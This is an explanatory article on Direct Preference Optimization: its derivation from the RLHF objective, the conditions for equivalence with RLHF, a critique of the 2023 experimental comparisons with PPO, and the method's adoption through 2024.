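# Theoretical derivation as evidence for preference-optimization methods

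## Learning from preferences and the derivation of DPO

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training that uses people's judgments about pairs of responses to steer the model towards the ones they prefer. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. Comparisons are attractive because they are often easier to collect than expert answers. A rater who could not write a good summary can still pick the better of two.

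The standard way of using such comparisons has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains one model to predict the raters' choices and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO, which replaces both steps with a single supervised loss like those used to train classifiers. They derived the loss algebraically from RLHF's own objective and offered the derivation, alongside experiments, as grounds for using the method. The derivation is only a few lines long, and how much it establishes depends on its assumptions.

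### Comparisons and the reward model

Here a language model is a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. To collect comparison data, a developer draws two responses to the same prompt, normally from the fine-tuned model, and asks a person which is better. Each record holds the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the dispreferred response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Most datasets keep only one rater's verdict or the majority's (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*), so the record seldom shows whether people were nearly unanimous or nearly evenly split.

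RLHF's first stage turns these choices into numbers. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score $r(x, y)$. It is often the fine-tuned language model itself with an extra layer on top that outputs a single value. Training it requires some rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

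Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$. The reward difference equals the log-odds of the preference, so a difference of 0 gives an even split, a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73.1% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it 95.3%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

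That formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift for each prompt, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. DPO depends on this indeterminacy.

The Bradley-Terry model also restricts which preferences can be represented. Suppose people choose A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 73.1% of the time. Both log-odds are 1, so under the model the log-odds of choosing A over C must be 2, or 88.1%. If people choose A over C only 80% of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but their preferences don't fit the model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that some set of scores reproduces the preferences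 exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses (A against B, B against C, C against A).

### The KL penalty and PPO

RLHF's second stage trains the policy to earn high reward. Reward alone would be a poor target, because the reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it learned from, and a policy in free pursuit of a high score can drift away from them or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage starts:

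$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so the trained policy stays close to the reference when β is large and is driven mainly by the reward when β is small.

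Because text comes in discrete tokens, gradients cannot pass back through the sampling of a response, so developers turned to reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm when DPO appeared was proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each iteration, the current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, the training code subtracts the KL penalty from each score, and an update makes the better-than-expected responses more likely. PPO clips its updates so that no single step moves the policy far. It also needs another network, the critic, to estimate the expected score, which adds computation and memory, as Liu, Fang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Some later algorithms drop the critic but keep the loop of sampling and scoring.

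### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same KL-regularized objective and asks what its best solution looks like. For a single prompt, define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{r(x, y')/\beta}.$$

This takes the reference policy, multiplies each response's probability by an exponential in its reward, and divides by the normalizing term $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives

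$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same distribution, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work and did not claim it as new.

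On its own the formula is not much use for training. $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100. The original step in DPO is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The intractable term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

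$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

This equation describes human choices using only the optimal policy and the reference policy. The reward has dropped out. What remains is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ (θ stands for the network's parameters) where $\pi^*$ stood, and to choose θ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. With $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, the loss is

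$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $r$ replaced by $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the implicit reward. DPO training is in effect fitting a reward model defined by the language model $\pi_\theta$. The optimal policy for that reward is $\pi_\theta$ itself, so finding it takes no further computation.

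Rafailov and colleagues show that requiring rewards to take this form loses no generality, provided that the reference policy gives every response some positive probability. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function produces one with exactly the form of an implicit reward. The subtraction shifts the rewards for all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. Among reward functions that differ only by such shifts, exactly one has this form.

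Each training comparison pushes the policy to raise $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ relative to $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The strength of the push is $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w))$, where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and the $\sigma$ factor is one half for every pair. Once the preferred response leads by 3 points of implicit reward, the factor is under 0.05 and the pair has almost no further influence. The comparisons can stay fixed throughout training because the loss doesn't require new samples from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

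### A worked example

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and β is 0.5.

In the closed-form solution for RLHF, the optimal odds of A against B are the reference odds times $e^{1/0.5}$. The reference odds are 1, so the optimal odds are $e^2$, about 7.39, which means a probability of 0.881 for A and 0.119 for B. If A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, always answering A gives a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 0.347, for a net of 0.653, which is lower than the optimum's net of 0.717.

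For DPO the reward is invisible and only choices appear. Under the Bradley-Terry model a reward difference of 1 makes raters choose A 73.1% of the time, and with unlimited data that is exactly the share in the dataset. Write $u$ for the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The average loss is

$$-0.731 \log \sigma(u) - 0.269 \log \sigma(-u),$$

and it bottoms out where the predicted share matches the observed one: $\sigma(u) = 0.731$, so $u = 1$. Because the reference odds are 1, $u$ is simply 0.5 times the log of the policy's odds. Those log-odds must then be 2, and the odds are again $e^2$.

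Chen and colleagues give one formula that covers both methods. If a share α of raters prefers A, the optimal odds are the reference odds multiplied by $(\alpha / (1 - \alpha))^{1/\beta}$. Here $0.731/0.269$ is $e$, and raising it to the power 2 gives the same answer. The result depends heavily on β. With β at 1, the policy would give A a probability of 73.1%, equal to the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the same mild preference would produce odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1.

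### The conditions behind "DPO does what RLHF does"

The example was built to work. For the result to carry over to a real training run, so that DPO yields the policy at which RLHF aims, five things have to be true:

- A finite best-fitting reward exists.
- The policy class (every policy that the network's parameters can produce) contains the optimum.
- The data cover the responses that the policy might give.
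- The data are unlimited.
- Training reaches the global minimum of the loss.

The first condition is weaker than assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is true. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state that the two methods match when preferences fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, then remark that the match holds more generally. Both methods fit scores to choices with the same logistic loss, so if the preferences break the triangle rule, both reach the same closest approximation, with the same error. The argument does require the best-fitting scores to be finite. When every rater prefers A to B, the log-odds are infinite, and no finite reward difference fits best.

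The second condition comes from the closed form, which Rafailov and colleagues derive for "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning one that allows any assignment of probabilities to responses. A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of these assignments. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that if some setting of the parameters has the true reward as its implicit reward, DPO finds that setting, which gives the RLHF policy. The corresponding theorem in Shi, Song and colleagues' *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward model's class contains the true reward and the policy's class contains the optimal policy. Under these assumptions, with unlimited data and exact optimization, RLHF and DPO both perform as well as any policy could.

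The role of coverage and unlimited data is less obvious. The DPO loss depends on the policy's probabilities only for responses in the dataset, so the data must provide information about the rest. Yet Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same set of optima on any dataset, even one that is small or has poor coverage. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy's implicit rewards range over the same functions and that the policy class contains the solutions, which makes the two methods different forms of the same fitting problem.

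The two data conditions are still needed. If the dataset is small or patchy, many rewards may fit it equally well, and two methods with the same set of optima can then reach different ones. A separate reward model with a different architecture may also fit a different reward to the same few comparisons. Finding the optimum for people's actual preferences, rather than for one sample of them, requires a large and broad sample whichever method is used.

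Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, that RLHF's optimal policy must itself give the preferred response the higher probability, which it does not always do. If the reference policy in the worked example instead gives A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.9, the optimal odds of A over B become $e^2/9$, about 0.82, so the best policy still answers B more often than A although most raters prefer A. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases. This seems wrong, because DPO's loss still reaches its minimum at an implicit reward difference of 1, which with these reference probabilities again means odds of $e^2/9$. Yang and colleagues' own equations for the two methods give the same result. Their condition raises a fair concern about whether the shared optimum is a policy anyone would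 want, but it does not affect whether the optima match.

### Optimum-level equivalence

Two methods have optimum-level equivalence when they have the same best solution. The derivation of DPO delivers this, under the conditions above, and nothing stronger. In particular it does not make the two objectives interchangeable away from the optimum. The worked example is small enough to check by hand (rewards of 1 and 0, reference probabilities of 0.5, β of 0.5):

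| Probability of A | RLHF objective (higher is better) | DPO loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.750 | 0.685 | 0.603 |
| 0.881 | 0.717 | 0.582 |
| 0.970 | 0.691 | 0.629 |

In both columns, the best policy answers A with probability 0.881, but some of the other policies rank differently. A policy that answers A 97% of the time is slightly better than one that answers A 75% of the time under the RLHF objective, but clearly worse under the DPO loss. A developer with a finite budget will stop short of the optimum, and can therefore end up with a policy that is the better compromise by one method's measure but not by the other's.

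Proving that two methods share an optimum also doesn't show how they reach it. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods in their own equivalence theorem have the same solution but follow different paths and converge at different rates. PPO learns from responses that the current policy has just generated, while DPO learns from a fixed set. One of them may be more sensitive to the learning rate, or need more comparisons to come equally close to the optimum. The algebra can't settle these questions because it doesn't include time, samples or step sizes. Even the claim that DPO is simpler to run rests on counting networks and sampling steps, which one could do without knowing that the optima coincide.

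## The 2023 argument that DPO was better than PPO

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023 and published it at NeurIPS that year. In the abstract, they claimed that DPO controls the sentiment of generated text better than PPO-based RLHF, matches or improves on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue, and is much simpler to implement and train. In a workshop version from the same year, they claimed only that DPO "matches or exceeds" RLHF at controlling sentiment. They argued partly from theory and partly from experiments, but most of the theory concerns whether DPO is as good as RLHF in principle, not whether it is better than PPO in practice.

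### What the theory could establish

The paper's Theorem 1 shows that implicit rewards lose no generality under the Bradley-Terry model or the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses. Although DPO ties the reward to the language model, it can still represent any preferences that a separate reward model could capture under these models, at least when the policy can take any form. The theorem therefore removes one reason to expect DPO to do worse than RLHF, but it is not evidence that DPO does better, because a separate reward model can represent the same preferences.

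Rafailov and colleagues also point out that DPO inherits the statistical consistency of the Bradley-Terry model, meaning that under suitable assumptions its estimate converges on the true value as the amount of data grows. RLHF's reward model minimizes the same kind of loss and has the same property. They call DPO a "theoretically-justified" way of optimizing preferences without reinforcement learning. This is a fair description, but the theory justifies using DPO to pursue RLHF's goal, and preferring it to PPO requires a further argument.

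The gap between the two claims can be written down. Let $J(\pi)$ be the RLHF objective, for a given reward and prompt. By the identity used in deriving DPO, $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. For the policies that two actual training runs produce, this gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) - J(\pi_{\text{PPO}}) = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{PPO}} \,\|\, \pi^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{DPO}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

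DPO does better on this measure exactly when its run ends closer to the shared optimum than PPO's. Optimum-level equivalence means that the same $\pi^*$ appears in both terms on the right, but it doesn't determine the size of either term. If both runs reached the optimum, the methods would tie. The argument that DPO was better therefore had to rest on better optimization, lower resource use or experimental results.

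### Why PPO might miss the optimum

One part of the theory does bear on optimization. Rafailov and colleagues use their framework to diagnose why actor-critic methods, the family of reinforcement-learning algorithms to which PPO belongs, may be unstable. They rewrite the RLHF objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

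The middle term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change which policy is best, but it does affect how noisy training is. A policy-gradient algorithm samples a response and adjusts its log-probability in proportion to its score. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from all the scores leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates much less noisy.

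The two-response example from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. The rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, the policy starts at 50% for each, β is 0.5, and training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of A. The gradient is 0.5 if the algorithm samples A and 0 if it samples B, so the average is 0.25. If the reward model instead gives 101 and 100, which represent the same preferences, the gradient is 50.5 for A and −50 for B. The average is still 0.25, but it would take well over 100,000 samples to determine its sign with confidence. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward makes the gradients 0.14 for A and 0.36 for B with either pair of rewards. Both are positive, so every sample raises the probability of A.

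DPO needs no baseline because the baseline cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. PPO has to estimate it, and uses a learned critic to do so. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a learned value function can itself be hard to optimize. They also note that some earlier work subtracted the reward of a human-written answer, which amounts to estimating the baseline from one sample. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a walk-through of one public PPO pipeline, describes a similar correction that shifts the rewards so that the human reference summaries score zero on average.

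So the diagnosis identifies a real source of noise, but PPO's users already had ways to reduce it. Only an experiment could show how much of the problem remains with the critic and the normalization in place, and the paper has none that isolates this. There is independent evidence that PPO was difficult to use. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), who present an open-source library for RLHF in *trlX*, report that good results depended on large batches and on rescaling the rewards. They also had to stop training early to keep the policy from overfitting to the reward model. Only some of these difficulties with PPO, as people used it in 2023, are related to a missing baseline.

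The argument that DPO needs less memory and computation is simpler and stronger. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) explain in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that a typical PPO program holds three or four models in memory and has to generate text throughout training. According to Havrilla and colleagues, generation can take up to ten times as long as a combined forward and backward pass, the computation behind a training update. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, and it generates nothing during training. This would be a good reason to use DPO even if the two methods produced equally good policies.

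### Sentiment control with a known reward

The experiment closest to the theory used a task in which the true reward was available. GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, was trained to continue the first few words of a film review with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier took the place of human raters. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six pairs, and labelled the continuation in each pair that the classifier scored as more positive as preferred. DPO trained on these pairs. One version of PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs, while another, PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), received the classifier's score directly.

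Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on both reward and KL divergence from the reference policy, because a policy can often gain reward simply by moving further from the reference. They did 22 training runs with different settings and recorded each policy's average true reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. A method's reward-KL frontier is the highest reward it attains at each level of divergence. DPO's frontier was above PPO's throughout and was also better than PPO-GT's.

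The theory helps to interpret this result. For a given reward, the exact optima at different values of β trace out the best possible frontier, so if PPO-GT had solved its own optimization problem, no other method could have beaten it. DPO did beat it, so PPO-GT must have fallen short of its optimum. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain the shortfall, because PPO-GT didn't use one. Rafailov and colleagues also took care with the baseline, trying both an off-the-shelf implementation and a modified one with normalized rewards and further tuning. This is the best evidence in the paper that DPO can be the better optimizer, but it comes from a small model on an easy task, and it doesn't show whether the weakness was in PPO generally or only in these runs.

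The experiment also breaks one of the conditions for equivalence, that a finite best-fitting reward exists. The classifier always chose the continuation with the higher score, even when the margin was narrow, whereas Bradley-Terry raters would sometimes choose the other one. The theorem that DPO shares RLHF's optimum therefore does not strictly apply here, so it is hard to credit the theorem with DPO's empirical success on this task.

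### Summaries of forum posts and news articles

The second task was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, for which OpenAI had collected human comparisons. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against human-written reference summaries. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57% at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always chooses the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, DPO's win rate fell much less, while PPO's could fall to the level of the base GPT-J model.

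Four percentage points is a small lead for an automated judge, and Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people. They set three kinds of summaries against PPO's at temperature 0, and recorded how often each kind won:

| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, prompt that also asks for concision | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
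| Supervised fine-tuning only, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose PPO's summaries slightly more often than DPO's. Rafailov and colleagues found that this prompt led GPT-4 to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people do, so they used the prompt about concision for their main results. The human verdicts make that choice reasonable, but changing the judge's instructions could still reverse the ranking. The human figure is more persuasive. It rests on 272 judgments, which, if they were all independent, would put the true rate between about 52% and 64%. Raters who saw the same pair agreed with each other only 65% of the time, so many of the pairs must have been close.

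The human raters preferred DPO to one particular PPO policy. Rafailov and colleagues name the public source of the fine-tuned GPT-J model, but not the source of the PPO policy trained from it. Weights & Biases describe a public pipeline for the same model and dataset that updated only eight of the model's layers during PPO. If the PPO policy came from a similar pipeline, the frozen layers could explain some of DPO's lead, but the DPO paper doesn't include enough information to tell. PPO is also sensitive to small implementation choices. Huang and colleagues list over 20 relevant details in their reproduction of RLHF on this task, and later comparisons of DPO and PPO, such as *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), pay more attention to how PPO is tuned.

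Rafailov and colleagues tested transfer by having the policies trained on Reddit posts summarize news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 0.36 at temperature 0 and 0.31 at temperature 0.25, compared with 0.26 and 0.23 for PPO. DPO did better even though PPO had trained on additional prompts without preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues call this initial evidence that DPO generalizes about as well as PPO. Their caution is appropriate because both policies lost most of their comparisons.

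An earlier result suggests that reinforcement learning could do better on this transfer. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 6.7-billion-parameter model also trained on Reddit posts wrote news summaries that raters scored above the references once the analysis controlled for length. The numbers cannot be compared directly, because that study used a different judge and controlled for length. Still, a score of 0.26 is low enough to raise doubts about whether this PPO policy represented the method well.

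The summarization task also tested DPO's derived loss against a cruder one. The "unlikelihood" baseline raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones, but it lacks the weight that makes DPO's updates smaller once a pair is well separated. On summarization, it produced meaningless text. That weight came from the derivation, so the derivation deserves some credit for leading to a loss that worked where an obvious alternative failed. The comparison is not evidence about PPO, which does not use the unlikelihood loss.

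### The missing PPO baseline in dialogue

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Each conversation ends with two possible responses, and a human marked the one they preferred. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses, then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's outputs with the dataset's preferred responses, but only for conversations with a single exchange.

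For this task, they tested a public PPO policy rather than training their own. A user called reciprocate had uploaded the model, *ppo_hh_pythia-6B*, to Hugging Face in January 2023. They could not find a prompt or sampling temperature that made it outperform the base Pythia-2.8B, which was less than half its size and had no preference training.

Such a poor result is better evidence about the checkpoint, or how to prompt it, than about PPO. The trlX documentation includes a recipe for PPO on the same Anthropic data, and Havrilla and colleagues used the library to train models on the helpfulness part of those data. At every model size they tested, human raters preferred the PPO model to the supervised one at least 60% of the time. It isn't clear that the uploaded checkpoint was one of these PPO models, and beating a supervised model is a different test from beating a prompted base model, which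 Havrilla and colleagues found to be relatively strong. But PPO could evidently produce a useful improvement on this kind of data.

Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO policy, so they used best-of-128 sampling as "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance". This method draws 128 responses from the supervised model, scores them with a learned reward model and returns the best. They justified the substitution by their results on TL;DR and by the fact that best-of-128 and PPO optimize the same reward function. DPO performed at least as well as best-of-128, and it was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in the dataset.

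The appeal to a shared reward uses theory to fill a gap in the evidence, but the inference is weak because two procedures can use the same reward and produce quite different policies. Best-of-128 applies a fixed amount of selection to an unchanged model, while PPO changes the model by an amount that depends on β, the number of updates and the quality of the optimization. In the same paper's sentiment experiment, DPO and PPO had nominally the same objective but ended with clearly different frontiers, which Rafailov and colleagues presented as a notable finding in DPO's favour. If a shared objective doesn't guarantee equal performance between DPO and PPO, a shared reward can't guarantee it between PPO and best-of-128.

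The direction of the error is unknown. Best-of-128 avoids the instabilities of reinforcement learning, so it may have been a stronger baseline than an ordinary PPO run. But a well-tuned PPO policy might equally have moved further towards high reward than selection among 128 samples allows. The dialogue result is still useful, since DPO matched with a single response what best-of-128 needed 128 responses and a reward model to achieve. However, it supports a comparison with PPO only if best-of-128 is a good proxy for PPO, which the experiment did not test.

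### Questions that the paper left open

Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged several limits. They had tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left much larger ones to future work. They said that generalization beyond the training distribution needed more comprehensive study. They also asked whether a DPO policy could label new responses itself, which would let it train on prompts without human comparisons, as PPO does with its reward model. Finally, they noted that the win rates computed by GPT-4 varied with the prompt.

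Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in dialogue performance late in DPO training and asked whether it was due to over-optimization, in which a policy's measured reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward may be just as inaccurate for responses outside the training data.

The question of model size was the first to get a partial answer. By March 2024, Huang and colleagues could list DPO-trained models with up to 70 billion parameters.

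## Why DPO spread so quickly

Within a year of the DPO paper, Meta had used the method in training Llama 3. Neither the theory nor the 2023 experiments had settled whether DPO was better than PPO, so the speed of adoption needs another explanation. People may have admired the derivation, wanted to save computation, or found DPO convenient because it suited public data and shared code. These causes are hard to separate, since the algebra is what made the method simple and reduced the computation it needed. But the record of who adopted DPO, and when, suggests that convenience and saved computation mattered more than admiration, and that none of the three had much effect until developers found data and settings that worked.

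### What DPO removes from the pipeline

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models in memory | Policy, reference policy, reward model, value model (the critic) | Policy, reference policy |
| What is left to train after supervised fine-tuning | Reward model, then policy and value model together | Policy |
| Text generation during training | New responses in every iteration | None |
| Data | Comparisons for the reward model, prompts for the policy | Comparisons |
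| Main settings | β, learning rates, sampling, clipping, reward scaling | β, learning rate |

The first row matters most to anyone with few GPUs. In one common setup, each parameter in training takes about 16 bytes (for the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages), while a frozen parameter takes 2. For a model with 7 billion parameters, DPO needs 112 GB for the policy and 14 GB for the reference policy, or 126 GB in all. If PPO's value model and reward model are the same size as the policy, they double the total to 252 GB. Both totals exclude memory for intermediate results.

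With DPO, the reference policy can also be removed from memory before training. The training responses are fixed, so a developer can compute all the reference log-probabilities in advance. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says this saves about half of peak memory. In the calculation above, it would save only 14 GB out of 126, because the optimizer's data take up far more memory than the frozen weights. PPO can't do this because its policy generates the responses during training.

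Many developers reduced memory use further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. PyTorch publishes a DPO recipe for Llama 3.1 8B that runs on one device with LoRA or on four GPUs without it. *Scripts for fine-tuning Llama 2 using the Hugging Face TRL library* reports fitting DPO for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on a single 4090, a consumer graphics card. LoRA reduces PPO's memory use as well, so these low hardware requirements are only partly due to DPO.

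Generation is the slowest part of PPO, as Havrilla and colleagues' measurements indicated. In *Life after DPO* (2024), a guest lecture at Stanford, Lambert called it very slow without specialized inference software and reported that a policy and a second model of 70 billion parameters each could barely fit on the large block of Google's TPU processors that his group was using. DPO's training loop, by contrast, looks almost the same as that of supervised fine-tuning. The loss takes about four lines of code once the log-probabilities are computed, and existing software for distributed training can run DPO with little change.

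DPO's advantage in hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, was smaller than its inventors suggested. Rafailov and colleagues claimed that the method needed no significant tuning, but developers had to find out that it worked best with unusually low learning rates, around 5 × 10⁻⁷. Nvidia's researchers found DPO slightly weaker than PPO in late 2023, but they had used a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, 18 times as high. The best β also depends on the model and the data, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DPO still has fewer settings than PPO, and each failed attempt takes less compute.

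DPO also made it easier to try public preference datasets, although a reward model for PPO can learn from them too. Rafailov and colleagues expected that developers would rather reuse these datasets than collect new comparisons. For cases where the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, they suggested first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference policy.

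DPO lets a developer try many preference datasets, which is a real advantage because the choice of dataset can greatly affect the results. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 14 preference datasets or versions of datasets, ranging from about 7,000 comparisons to 500,000. The starting model averaged 56.8 across their benchmarks. The best dataset, a version of UltraFeedback with 60,908 comparisons, raised the average to 61.0, whereas Anthropic's much larger human-labelled set raised it to 58.1 and one collection from Chatbot Arena lowered it to 51.5. For PPO, they used only five of the datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 examples to save computation.

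### From the paper to Llama 3

Rafailov and colleagues released the DPO paper on 29 May 2023. According to Lambert, many groups were then struggling to build open versions of the RLHF pipeline, and most open models described as aligned had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. One exception was StableVicuna, whose developers had used PPO and public datasets that spring.

Library support came within about three months. Hugging Face's TRL, an open-source library for training language models on preferences, added a DPO trainer in version 0.5.0. The release notes, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, describe DPO as a way to do RL training "without having to rely on a reward model". Argilla's tutorial *RLHF and alternatives*, dated 30 August 2023, already used the new trainer. TRL already supported PPO, and the same release fixed bugs in the PPO trainer, so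 anyone who installed the library that summer could use either method.

DPO models first attracted wide attention in the autumn, with Zephyr-β. Hugging Face's researchers made it by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels came from an AI model. They also found the low learning rates that later became standard. Zephyr-β scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. In November, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2, whose largest version was the first DPO model with 70 billion parameters and scored 7.89.

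Lambert worked on Tülu 2 and is also the main chronicler of this period, so his account is first-hand but not detached. In *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in early December 2023, he gave the loss itself little credit and attributed both breakthroughs to data and hyperparameter exploration. He thought it was partly chance that the breakthrough models had used DPO rather than PPO.

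The public argument over whether DPO could replace reinforcement learning grew heated only after these successes. Lambert says the argument really began with Tülu 2. On 21 November, Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor who had worked on RLHF, objected that DPO was poorly suited to initial training on real data because it lacked exploration. A week later Sasha Rush, who works on language models, asked whether PPO was "inherently necessary", which started a long dispute on Twitter.

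Larger companies then adopted DPO. Mistral had used it for Mixtral by early 2024, and Meta used both PPO and DPO for Llama 3, launched that April. For Tülu 3, released in November 2024, the Allen Institute applied DPO to a larger collection of AI-labelled comparisons. Some of these included responses from the model in training, which made the data collection more like PPO's.

### The reasons that developers gave

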